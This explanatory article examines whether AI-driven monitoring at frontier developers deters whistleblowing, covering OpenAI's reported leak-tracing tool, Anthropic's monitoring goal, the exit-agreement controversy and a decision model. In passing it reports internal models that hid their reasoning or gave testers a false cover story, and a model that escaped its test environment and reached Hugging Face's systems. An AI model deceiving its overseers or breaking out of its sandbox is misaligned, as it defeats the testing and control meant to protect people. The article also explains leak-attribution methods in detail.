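# Does AI monitoring of staff deter whistleblowing at AI developers?

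## Whistleblowing, leaking and staff monitoring at AI developers

Whistleblowing at AI developers is the reporting of wrongdoing or serious danger by people who work for companies that build advanced AI systems. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called frontier developers. They hold designs and data that competitors and foreign intelligence services have reason to want, and like other technology companies, they monitor what employees do on company systems. Some have begun to use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of this monitoring. These models can read and score far more messages, documents and access records than a security team could.

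An employee who warns a regulator about a dangerous model can leave much the same trail as one who sells it. Both open sensitive files, perhaps copy a few, and then contact somebody outside the company. Monitoring that catches thieves may therefore also identify legitimate whistleblowers, and staff who know this may decide to say nothing. How often that happens at AI developers is disputed, and there is little direct measurement of it.

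### Why employees often know first

Developers train, test and often use new models internally before releasing them to the public. During that period, almost everyone who can observe a model's behavior works for the developer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that many catastrophic risks could emerge long before release. Outsiders may have no way to learn of these risks unless an insider speaks up.

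Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI appear to see much that the public does not. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything the two companies had put on sale, and colleagues who no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or had produced a false "cover story" for the people checking it. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no figure for how many employees share the fear, so the article is good evidence that the fear exists but weak evidence of how common it is. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. People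 at both companies are also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would leave outsiders dependent on employees for news of them indefinitely.

Much of what worries potential whistleblowers at AI developers breaks no law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and told a government body, because US protections for private-sector workers generally cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing. Koch has an interest in the issue, having founded a group that lobbies for whistleblowers at AI companies, but employees had made the same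 complaint about the law two years earlier.

### What the terms mean

- Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or serious danger, by someone inside an organisation, to a person or body able to act on it.
- A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever its motive.
- A protected disclosure is a report that a statute shields from retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or any other penalty that a person suffers for having made it. Protection depends on what the report contains, who receives it and who makes it.
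- A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or action because they fear that someone is watching or will punish them.
- An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, sabotages or discloses what the organisation entrusted to them.

A single act can be whistleblowing, a leak and a protected disclosure, because the terms depend on different things. Whistleblowing depends on what is disclosed and to whom, a leak on whether the employer permitted the disclosure, and a protected disclosure on the law where the person works.

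A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the right hardware can use them to run the model. An engineer who sells them is leaking, and this is the clearest kind of insider threat. The sale is not whistleblowing and cannot be a protected disclosure, because the engineer has not told anyone about wrongdoing or danger.

An employee who gives a reporter a product's launch date has leaked, though the harm may be slight. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. A launch date alone is not a warning, but it becomes part of one if the employee also tells the reporter that the safety team cannot finish its tests by then. Software that searched outgoing messages for the date would flag both disclosures.

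A researcher who tells a regulator that the company skipped a required test is a whistleblower, but whether her disclosure is protected depends on what required the test. If a statute did, she has reported a violation of law, which is what whistleblower statutes most commonly protect. If only the company's own safety framework did, she may fall outside state laws, which Sayidali and colleagues note mostly cover reports of legal violations. OpenAI promises its own staff more than that. They may report to an outside authority without telling the company first, and they may raise concerns about breaches of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

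A researcher who discusses a risky design with a third-party evaluator is harder to classify. These evaluators are outside organisations that a developer lets examine its models or incidents, such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of humans losing control of AI. If the company has cleared the researcher to share the design, the conversation is ordinary work. If it has cleared only part of the design, sharing the rest is a leak, and may also be whistleblowing. An evaluator can press the company and may be able to publish its findings, but it cannot order anyone to do anything, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it is "able to act". OpenAI tells its staff they are always free to report to outside authorities, and its examples are regulators, law enforcement and legislatures, not evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in 2026. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI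 employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they blame their outspokenness or their work with outside researchers, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information.

### Routes for raising a concern

A worried employee can go to a manager, an internal hotline, the board, a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator or a journalist. On any of these routes, monitoring could expose the employee by picking up the report itself or traces surrounding it, such as the files the person opened that week, a draft in a company document, a calendar entry, or a message asking a colleague whether the test had really not been run. A careful person can keep the report off company systems, but the other traces are much harder to avoid because most of them come from doing the job.

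Most concerns start with a manager or a team discussion, and OpenAI encourages this for AI safety concerns because, it says, they take a lot of context to evaluate. Employees who raise concerns this way do so openly, so monitoring has no identity to uncover. But if a story on the same subject later appears in the press, the people who objected in writing are obvious suspects, and a language model can find all of them in one search. AIWI, the campaign group that Koch founded, warns that speaking up internally may raise an employee's risk. It cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that reporting to a manager is riskier than reporting to a regulator, because if most people report internally first, internal whistleblowers would make up a high share of cases even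 if internal reporting were fairly safe.

OpenAI has run an anonymous Integrity Line since April 2024 and tells staff that it has no way to access a report's metadata to work out who sent it. That assurance concerns reports made through the line, and a company laptop could still hold a record of someone reading the policy and opening the hotline's page a minute later. A report's content can also help identify the sender. If only five people know that a test did not happen, an anonymous report about it probably came from one of them.

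Employees can raise concerns with the board through the company or by writing to directors personally. At OpenAI, for example, the compliance team may pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee. A message sent to directors from a work account can be monitored like any other, and directors may hand it back to management. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says that the company admonished him for sharing a memo about its security with the board, and later fired him for leaking. Zvi, who summarised the account in *OpenAI #8*, cautioned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

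An employee can call a regulator or legislator from a private phone without leaving anything for the employer to read. But the official will usually want documents, and copying them leaves a trace. OpenAI classes taking its documents outside its IT system as theft "unless protected by law". An access log can record that someone copied a file but not that they meant to send it to a state attorney general, so an alert would reach the security team before anyone there could know whether the law protected the copying.

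When a researcher talks to an evaluator, the company has usually arranged the contact. It may hold the meeting invitations and shared files, so it can easily see that the two are talking and how often. It cannot tell from those records whether a given conversation went beyond what it had agreed to share. Somebody has to judge that from the content, and staff whose job involves talking to evaluators often will have the longest record to judge.

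Disclosing to journalists carries the most legal risk. OpenAI notes that even in the European Union, which protects whistleblowers more than most places, public disclosure may be protected only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public or an earlier report that did not lead to timely action. Monitoring matters here mainly after publication, through leak attribution, which traces a story back to the people who could have supplied it. Those who opened the leaked document will normally include many who never spoke to a reporter.

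An employee might try to avoid monitoring by moving sensitive conversations to a private messaging app. However, OpenAI lists "unauthorized creation/use of alternative communication channels" among its examples of security misconduct. The wording doesn't make clear to potential whistleblowers whether discussing a safety concern with a colleague on their personal phones would break the rule.

### The 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

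The public argument over silence at AI companies began with exit agreements. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Anyone who declined to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

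Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. He had resigned after losing confidence that the company would responsibly build artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people in all areas), according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

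Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained hundreds of internal documents. According to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, some of the clawback provisions reportedly carried the signatures of Altman and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Some employees had only a week to decide, and most signed. By the definitions above, whoever gave Vox the documents leaked them, and also reported a practice for which the company apologised.

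OpenAI reversed course within a week of the first story. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. It also released them from non-disparagement terms unless the obligation was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as a release for a majority of past employees. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee recalled that even after his release he thought he could not mention that the agreement had existed, and he kept quiet until the company's HR department gave him permission.

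On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. In it Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while government oversight is weak, that confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking to anyone except the company itself, and that ordinary whistleblower law falls short because it concentrates on illegal activity. They asked companies to commit to four things:

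- to make or enforce no agreement that bars criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way for staff and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture in which they can raise such concerns openly, including to the public, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
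- not to retaliate against people who publish risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed.

The letter's signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should use it before going public. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. Of the five still working at a frontier developer, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. The group is small and self-selected, and its members' choices show how some employees weighed the risk of speaking but not what they feared most. The letter does not mention monitoring.

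OpenAI responded by pointing to its hotline and its board safety committee, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. That summer, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators and had made workers waive whistleblower awards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Senators also asked the company that summer about its safety promises and employment practices, in *Letter to OpenAI* (2024) from Senator Schatz's office.

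OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. In answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private. Transformer reported the next month that Anthropic was about to publish its policy. California passed a law with protections for some AI staff in September 2025, and bills are before Congress.

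Of the letter's requests, OpenAI has gone furthest on the one about agreements, since it dropped the clauses that set off the dispute. It also has an anonymous hotline, but the signatories had asked for anonymity that staff could verify, and employees must take the company's word that the hotline cannot identify them. OpenAI has changed little in response to the request that staff be able to publish concerns after other channels fail. It still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets except in disclosures that the law protects, according to the notice that accompanied its revised policy (OpenAI, 2026).

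## How AI developers use language models to monitor their staff

Security teams can look for staff who leak company secrets by hand, reading access logs and searching email for a few likely words. Two frontier developers now appear to be giving part of this work to language models. According to one anonymous source, OpenAI uses a language model to trace news stories back to the staff who could have supplied them. Anthropic says on its website that it plans to have AI search records of its own development work for insider threats, but it describes this as a goal, not a system already running.

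### OpenAI's leak-finding tool

In February 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's security team uses a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. The story cited one person familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the team gives the text to this version of ChatGPT, which can search internal documents and employees' email and Slack messages. It lists the files or channels that contained the published information and the people who had access to them.

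The Decoder's summary does not specify whether "had access" means that people were permitted to open a file or that they actually opened it. According to a news aggregator's one-line summary of Stephanie Palazzolo's original report, the tool compares news articles with access logs, which record who opened a file and when. If that is right, OpenAI can narrow a search from a whole department to the people who opened a particular file before the article came out.

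Other outlets repeated the story, and some added to it. *OpenAI launched a custom ChatGPT that monitors employees' correspondence*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, relayed a claim that the tool uses context to find a match even when a reporter has paraphrased the original. It also cited another outlet, WinBuzzer, for the claim that the tool can cut an investigation from weeks to minutes. Both claims are third-hand. The claim about paraphrase is plausible because language models are good at matching text by meaning. The claim about speed probably applies only to the search, since somebody still has to check the results and interview people.

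These repeated accounts don't confirm the story, because they all go back to the same article and the same unnamed person. The tool probably does exist, though, since it would not be hard to build and OpenAI already seems to have most of the parts. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI engineers had recently presented the design of an internal AI agent that draws on Slack messages and Google Docs and lets employees analyse data by asking questions in ordinary language. Court filings described in UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* also mention an AI tool that staff could use to find internal documents. A leak-finder could be a similar tool with wider permissions, although OpenAI has not said how it works.

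A tool that reads OpenAI's Slack would have access to a large amount of staff communication. Former employees told The Information that everyone at the company, which then had about 3,000 people, constantly used Slack to discuss their work. The archive therefore probably contains complaints and tentative concerns as well as decisions. The same article reported that OpenAI had planned to let customers and its own employees search Slack from ChatGPT, but that managers cancelled the feature weeks before launch without telling the engineers why. The cancellation is only weak evidence against the leak-finding tool, because an employer can usually access its own Slack messages in other ways.

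The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether the tool had ever identified a leaker, and The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Faces Internal Conflict Over Adult Content Feature* (2026) found no confirmation that it had. ITC.ua knew of no public evidence that anyone had lost a job because of it. The Asia Business Daily also covered the firing of Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed an adult-content feature for ChatGPT, but gave no evidence that the tool played any part. OpenAI said it dismissed Beiermeister for discriminating against a colleague, which Beiermeister denies.

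OpenAI had published no detailed comment on the system's design or scale when ITC.ua covered the story. In October 2026 it later said its models had helped staff in a different security investigation, by helping them understand a recording device hidden in a conference room, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. That investigation concerned hardware, so it does not confirm that a model searches staff messages. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees the same month does not confirm it either. The evidence made public in that case consists mainly of Signal chats on personal phones that security officers had asked the employees to unlock, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

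### Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety and security targets, includes a goal of moving toward an "eyes on everything" state for internal AI development, with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic (2026) wants its internal environment to be "intensively monitored and comprehensively understood". It aims to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" and then use AI to analyse them for problems including "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI) and security threats".

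Anthropic says this monitoring is meant to prevent theft and sabotage of its models, to check that the company is following the Constitution (its published account of how its Claude models should behave), and to make sure that no outside attacker, employee or AI model has manipulated a model's training. AI agents that write code and run experiments can do many of the same kinds of damage as an employee, so Anthropic has reason to watch them closely. Because people and agents may work on the same code and files, a system built mainly to catch misbehaving agents could also collect much of the information needed to monitor people.

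The goal does not mention messages or email. Records of training runs, code changes and access to model weights would clearly count as "critical AI development activities". A Slack conversation in which two researchers argue over whether a model is safe to train further might also count, depending on how Anthropic defines the term. Staff may know more about this than the public, because Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees. It redacted parts of the published version, partly to keep details of its current protections from attackers.

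Public sources don't show how far the work has got. The 19 October 2026 version of the roadmap logs twelve updates since April, none about this goal. The goal's wording and date have not changed since at least May, when Anthropic published an earlier version of the page. The log does record progress on other goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists one, on testing its safeguards, that had the same January deadline and that the company completed on 6 October. So Anthropic had probably not finished the monitoring work by mid-October. But a half-built system might not appear in the log, which mostly records goals that the company has completed or changed.

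Outsiders will also find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the goal, since a company can move toward the "eyes on everything" state without reaching it. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic sets a stricter test, saying it expects to have reached that state by the time its AI could fully automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which reviewed the roadmap when it first appeared, stressed that Anthropic calls these items public goals, not commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it has failed to carry it out, but it can change any of them.

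OpenAI's reported tool starts from a published article, so an employee's quiet call to a regulator would not trigger it unless something about the matter later reached the press. Anthropic's planned system would search records whether or not anything had leaked, so it could flag an employee who was still copying files for a report to a regulator.

Central records could help whistleblowers prove misconduct. Zvi notes that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect itself against insiders, including chief executives. Records thorough enough to do that would also preserve evidence of a manager ordering staff to skip a test, which an employee might otherwise struggle to prove. Their usefulness depends on who can search and delete them. If only the security team can, and it reports to the managers in question, the records would do little to help the employee.

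### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The evidence above covers two companies and does not show whether Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI do anything similar. All three train capable language models and could connect one to their staff messages without much difficulty, but neither that ability nor strict secrecy rules are evidence that they have. ITC.ua observed that companies such as Apple and Tesla are also known for strict confidentiality, and an employer can enforce such rules with ordinary logs and interviews.

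Tracking software on staff computers may record which programs a person opens, which websites they visit or what they type. Employers often install it to measure productivity, and it becomes language-model monitoring only if a model reads the records. It could still matter a great deal to whistleblowers, because it can capture activity that never passes through company chat or email. If an employee opened a regulator's complaints page on a work laptop, the software could record the visit, and a model searching the records later would easily recognise what the page was for.

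### How leak attribution works

Leak attribution covers more than OpenAI's reported tool, and investigators did it long before language models existed. For example, a developer with 5,000 staff might want to find out who told a newspaper that the developer's newest model hid its reasoning from testers in 14 of 200 trials, and that managers then cut the next round of testing from three weeks to one.

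1. The investigators break the story into separate facts and set aside anything already public. They are left with the figure of 14 in 200 and the cut from three weeks to one.
2. They look for the places where each fact existed in writing. The figure appears in one results file, and the cut appears in one planning channel on Slack.
3. They list the people who could have seen those places. The log shows that 60 people opened the results file before the story came out. Only 12 of them also belonged to the planning channel.
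4. They rank the 12 by timing and wording. Someone who opened the file for the first time two days before publication goes above someone who opens it every morning for work. Someone whose messages sound like the article's unnamed source goes higher still.

Specific facts help identify the source of a leak far more than general ones. If the newspaper had written only that staff were worried about the new model, anybody in the company could have been the source. Mistakes can be the most useful of all. Suppose an early draft of the results file had the figure 14 and the final version had 16. A story that used 14 would point to someone who had read the draft, perhaps one of five people instead of 60. Some employers deliberately create such differences by giving each recipient a slightly altered copy of the same document, a method called a canary trap.

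The method works poorly when information is widely shared. If someone had posted the trial results in a channel open to the whole company, the list would contain 5,000 names and be almost useless. OpenAI may have had this problem. Staff with access to its source code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to sources cited by UA.News, although OpenAI said it kept its most sensitive work under strict controls. As developers restrict files to fewer people, mainly to make theft harder, they also make it easier to work out who spoke to a reporter.

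The accounts of OpenAI's tool match the second and third steps, finding the files and listing the people with access. They do not describe ranking by wording, which would move people up the list if they had objected in writing. In the example, a researcher who wrote in the planning channel that one week of testing was reckless would rank near the top.

### What a language model adds to keyword search

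Ordinary search software looks for particular words. An investigator who takes "testing" and "three weeks" from a newspaper report and searches staff messages for them will miss one that says, "so we're just not doing the long run before launch, apparently". A language model can recognise that the message and the report describe the same decision. It can also match a nickname to a project, or a joke to the event behind it, if there is enough context nearby.

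Language models have also made it much cheaper to read staff messages. Suppose each of the 5,000 staff writes 50 messages on each of 250 working days, or 62.5 million messages a year in total. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 174,000 hours to read them, or about 87 years of full-time work. Language models process text in fragments called tokens. At about 40 tokens a message, the year's messages come to 2.5 billion tokens. If processing a million tokens costs one dollar, the model can read them all for about $2,500. A well-designed system would cost even less, because it would sort the messages by meaning in advance and have the model read only the few hundred closest to each fact in the story.

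These figures are rough, but they show why faster searches could change what companies investigate. If tracing a leak takes several people a few weeks, a company will probably do it only for leaks that hurt it, such as stolen designs. If it takes an afternoon, the company can trace the source of every unflattering story, including those from people worried about safety. It is not known whether any developer does this.

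Models can also make mistakes that a keyword search does not, such as treating two messages as equivalent when they describe different tests, or giving a confident reason for suspecting the wrong person. An investigator can easily check a model's claim that a file contains a certain figure by opening the file. It is much harder to check a claim that one employee's writing resembles an anonymous quotation, since there may be nothing definite to check it against. Little is publicly known about how often such errors happen, and OpenAI has released no figures for its own tool.

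### Who ends up on the list

The 12 people left in the example are those who had the opportunity to know both facts. The source may not be among them, because people tell each other things at lunch and send each other screenshots, but the list would look like strong evidence to a security team that began with 5,000 names. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the source opened the results file, and an 80% chance that a source who had opened it also belonged to the planning channel. The chance that the source is on the list is then 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%. If all 12 people are equally likely to be the source, each has a 5% chance.

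Each of the 12 employees the method flagged is 95% likely to be innocent. The remaining 5% chance of guilt is about 250 times the 0.02% chance for an employee picked at random.

One researcher had called the shorter schedule reckless. If people who leak critical stories are five times as likely as their colleagues to have criticised the decision in writing beforehand, the probability that she is the leaker rises from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 5. She is by far the strongest suspect, though there is still a 79% chance that she did not leak the story. These numbers are invented, and a company with better logs could identify the leaker more reliably. But if the security team questions the top name on the list, it will usually be questioning someone who had complained but not leaked.

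Even a perfect list would not answer the legal question. Suppose two of the 12 spoke to someone outside. One gave the story to the newspaper, and the other called a state regulator from her own phone and correctly reported that the shorter schedule broke a legal requirement. Both opened the results file on the same afternoon and belonged to the planning channel, so the company's records on them are almost identical and don't show which disclosure the law protects. The security team can't solve this by telling the model to leave out anyone who has made a lawful report, because the team would first have to know who those people are.

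A lawful report to a regulator can also end up in the press. The regulator might open an inquiry, and someone there might talk to a reporter. If the company then tried to trace the leak, it would be led to the employee who made the report, even though she never spoke to the press.

Her report would then probably come out in an interview rather than in the search. An investigator with 12 names will ask each person whether they have discussed the tests with anyone outside the company. An employee who has gone to a regulator can tell the truth and identify herself, refuse to answer and draw attention, or lie and give the company a separate reason to dismiss her. The other 11 can truthfully say no, except the one who talked to the newspaper.

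## The view that monitoring silences safety concerns

Several people who work with whistleblowers argue that frontier developers are scaring their staff out of warning anyone. OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 prompted much of this argument, so the argument mostly concerns how companies treat employees they have already identified. The narrower claim, that AI makes identification more likely, comes from writing about workplaces in general.

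In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a Fortune commentary, Koch (2026) and his co-writers Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that OpenAI has policed its safety staff but not its own behaviour. They criticise the voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, in which the large developers promised, among other things, to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. Under a voluntary scheme, they argue, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. They point out that OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Two days after signing the accord, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who dispute the grounds for their dismissal. One of them had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator.

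Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, wants more staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He thinks such pressure works because many employees want to do the right thing, and because companies fear losing staff who decide they are working for the bad guys. He expects the pressure to matter more as AI speeds up, since governments often won't have time to act. One of his examples is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, which he says would have made it extremely hard to halt a dangerous training run. The text leaked, critics attacked it, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the language overriding state laws, though less than Wiblin wanted. The leak may not have come from an employee, because people outside the company had seen the draft.

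*AI's Potential Chilling Effect on Corporate Whistleblowing* (Luskin, 2024) deals directly with AI monitoring. Luskin relies largely on Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who warns that companies can turn software installed to catch fraud on the people who report it. The software cannot identify whistleblowers, but it can flag unusual patterns for an analyst. Luskin worked for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, and her claim that companies "will undoubtedly retaliate" against anyone they suspect is too strong. Koch himself says that plenty of companies handle internal reports well.

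### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument, but together they support something like this:

1. Warnings about dangerous AI depend on insiders.
2. An insider who is considering a warning weighs the chance that the company will identify and punish her.
3. Language models raise the chance that it will identify her.
4. Most of the benefit of a warning goes to other people, while she bears most of the cost.
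5. So insiders will keep some warnings to themselves, including some that the public badly needed.

In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview recorded in August 2025, Koch gave an example of the dependence on insiders. He said that at one frontier company, which he didn't name, monitoring for misuse of the model had been broken for three or four weeks after a major release. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing. Koch thought that a few thousand people worldwide were in a position to see the most serious problems, and that perhaps dozens would ever have to decide whether to speak up. Outsiders do discover some problems themselves, as Hugging Face did when it was the victim of one.

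There is also some evidence that insiders weigh the risk of punishment. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024), Kokotajlo said that several serving OpenAI employees had signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. Transformer noted that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without showing cause, and that they could lose large future payouts. Koch's group has also surveyed insiders at AI companies. One respondent expected that using the official channels would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. Koch gave no sample size and spread the survey partly through his own network, so the survey is a poor guide to how common such fears are.

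The survey also found reasons for silence unrelated to getting caught. About half of respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge whether a risk was serious. All of them doubted that a government would understand a report or act on it. These people might stay silent even without monitoring.

The step about language models has the least direct support. They could plausibly help a company find a source by making it easier to read large numbers of messages, but nobody has published a measurement of how much they help.

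The claim that most of the benefit of whistleblowing goes to others has exceptions. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays some whistleblowers a percentage of the penalties their information leads to. But a warning that a model is dangerous often won't lead to a penalty, so the whistleblower won't receive an award.

### A simple decision model

A short rule captures the argument. A person speaks if

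V > p × r × L

where V is the value she places on speaking, in dollars, p is the chance that the company identifies her, r is the chance that it retaliates if it does, and L is what she would lose.

Let L be $2 million, roughly the equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. The other numbers are invented. Suppose r is 50%, p is 10%, and an employee who has seen a skipped test values speaking up at $250,000. Her expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $100,000, so she speaks up.

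If the company then starts using a language model to trace leaks and p rises to 40%, her expected loss becomes $400,000 and she stays silent, even though the danger and her concern about it haven't changed. She stays silent whenever p is above V ÷ (r × L), which for her is 25%.

Other employees will place a different value on speaking up. Suppose ten employees have values from $60,000 to $600,000, in steps of $60,000. Suppose also that the people who know about a given danger are drawn at random from employees like these, and that each decides alone whether to speak up.

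| Chance of identification | Expected loss | Employees of ten who would speak | Chance of a warning if one person knows | Chance of a warning if three people know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | 9 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 20% | $200,000 | 7 | 70% | 97.3% |
| 40% | $400,000 | 4 | 40% | 78.4% |

Monitoring does much more harm when only one person knows about a problem, which is also when a leak is easiest to trace. A developer that restricts its most dangerous work to a handful of staff therefore makes warnings about that work less likely, because fewer people could give one and each would be easier to identify.

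The model also shows why an employee might withhold a very valuable warning. Suppose the warning would spare the public $50 million of harm. If the employee received that benefit herself, she would speak even if she were certain the company would identify her, since her expected loss would be only $1 million. In reality she receives almost none of it, so her V consists mostly of conscience and concern for other people, and few people would give up a million dollars for those reasons.

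p is the employee's own estimate, so a monitoring tool can deter people who have heard of it even if it never works. The chance of retaliation, r, matters just as much. If everyone trusted the company never to punish a lawful warning, r would be zero and no amount of monitoring would deter lawful warnings.

This is why the dismissals matter to the argument, even though nobody has shown that a language model played any part in them. KJZZ reported that the three researchers had warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Sayidali and colleagues argued similarly about an earlier OpenAI dismissal that when almost nobody can prove a firing was retaliation, the firing sends a message to everyone still inside. A company could send that message by accident if it fired someone for a good reason that it couldn't make public. If staff came to put r at 75% and p at 20%, the expected loss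 in the example would triple to $300,000.

Two million dollars may also be too low for L. Koch mentioned people losing their place in the industry and retaliation claims that last five to seven years. He recalled, though he wasn't sure of the details, that Tyler Shultz, who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, had to put up about $400,000 in legal costs.

### What people stop doing before they report

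Under the rule, silence carries no risk, but an employee who says nothing to outsiders can still be suspected of somebody else's leak. In the earlier example of a newspaper story about shortened testing, the researcher who had called the new schedule reckless was the most likely suspect, even though she probably hadn't leaked anything. She could have lowered that risk by not writing the message that criticized the schedule. People who believe that monitoring silences concerns therefore expect much of the damage to come early, when staff decide not to write drafts or questions.

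According to Zvi's report of Leopold Aschenbrenner's account, the main official reason for his dismissal from OpenAI was a brainstorming memo in Google Docs that he had shared with outside researchers six months before, after taking out the confidential parts. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027–2028. It also called him "unforthcoming" because he couldn't remember who had received the memo. A colleague who believed this account would have reason to be careful with drafts, and more reason if a language model monitored staff, since it can find a half-finished thought from years ago as easily as yesterday's email.

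Careful wording can also leave a whistleblower without legal protection. Koch described a Google employee who had reported research misconduct internally and lost their job. The employee's emails happened to include a word, "fraud" as Koch remembered it, that helped bring the complaint within the law's protection. An employee who fears a search would probably avoid that word, and would then have neither the protection nor a clear record of having raised the problem.

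Staff may also stop consulting each other. Many insiders doubt their own judgment and could check it with a colleague, but a written question leaves a record that implicates both people. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, has said that consulting others helped him a lot when he was an outside tester of GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022. The safety measures he saw alarmed him, so he asked friends in AI safety whether he was right to worry, and one suggested going to the board. Soon after he did, OpenAI removed him from the programme on the grounds that he had talked to people outside. Monitoring played no part, because he hadn't hidden the conversations. Labenz thinks that without his friends he might have gone to the press. He later learned that OpenAI had better safeguards than it had shown him, so a public warning would have been partly mistaken. If staff stop consulting each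 other, they may give fewer and worse warnings.

It is harder to show that uncertainty about what the company watches deters people more than known rules do. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes the fired researchers asking OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* argued that the remaining staff must wonder whether OpenAI gave its real reasons for the firings. West wants employers to tell staff what they monitor and with which software.

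In the decision model, uncertainty about the risk of identification matters only when it keeps an employee from choosing a safer way to report. Otherwise, her expected loss is the same whether the risk is 20% or equally likely to be 5% or 35%. For example, she might be able to report by hotline or by email, one with a 5% risk of identification and the other with a 35% risk. If she knows which is which, she takes the safer one, at an expected loss of $50,000. If she has to guess, her expected loss is $200,000, and she stays silent if she values speaking up at $150,000.

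Clear rules on monitoring help only if they leave at least one reporting route unwatched and staff believe that it is. A clear notice that the company reads everything could deter more people than a vague one. Staff must also have read the rules. In Koch's survey, 55% of respondents worked at a company that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, but they did not know that it existed or where to find it.

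### Objections and replies

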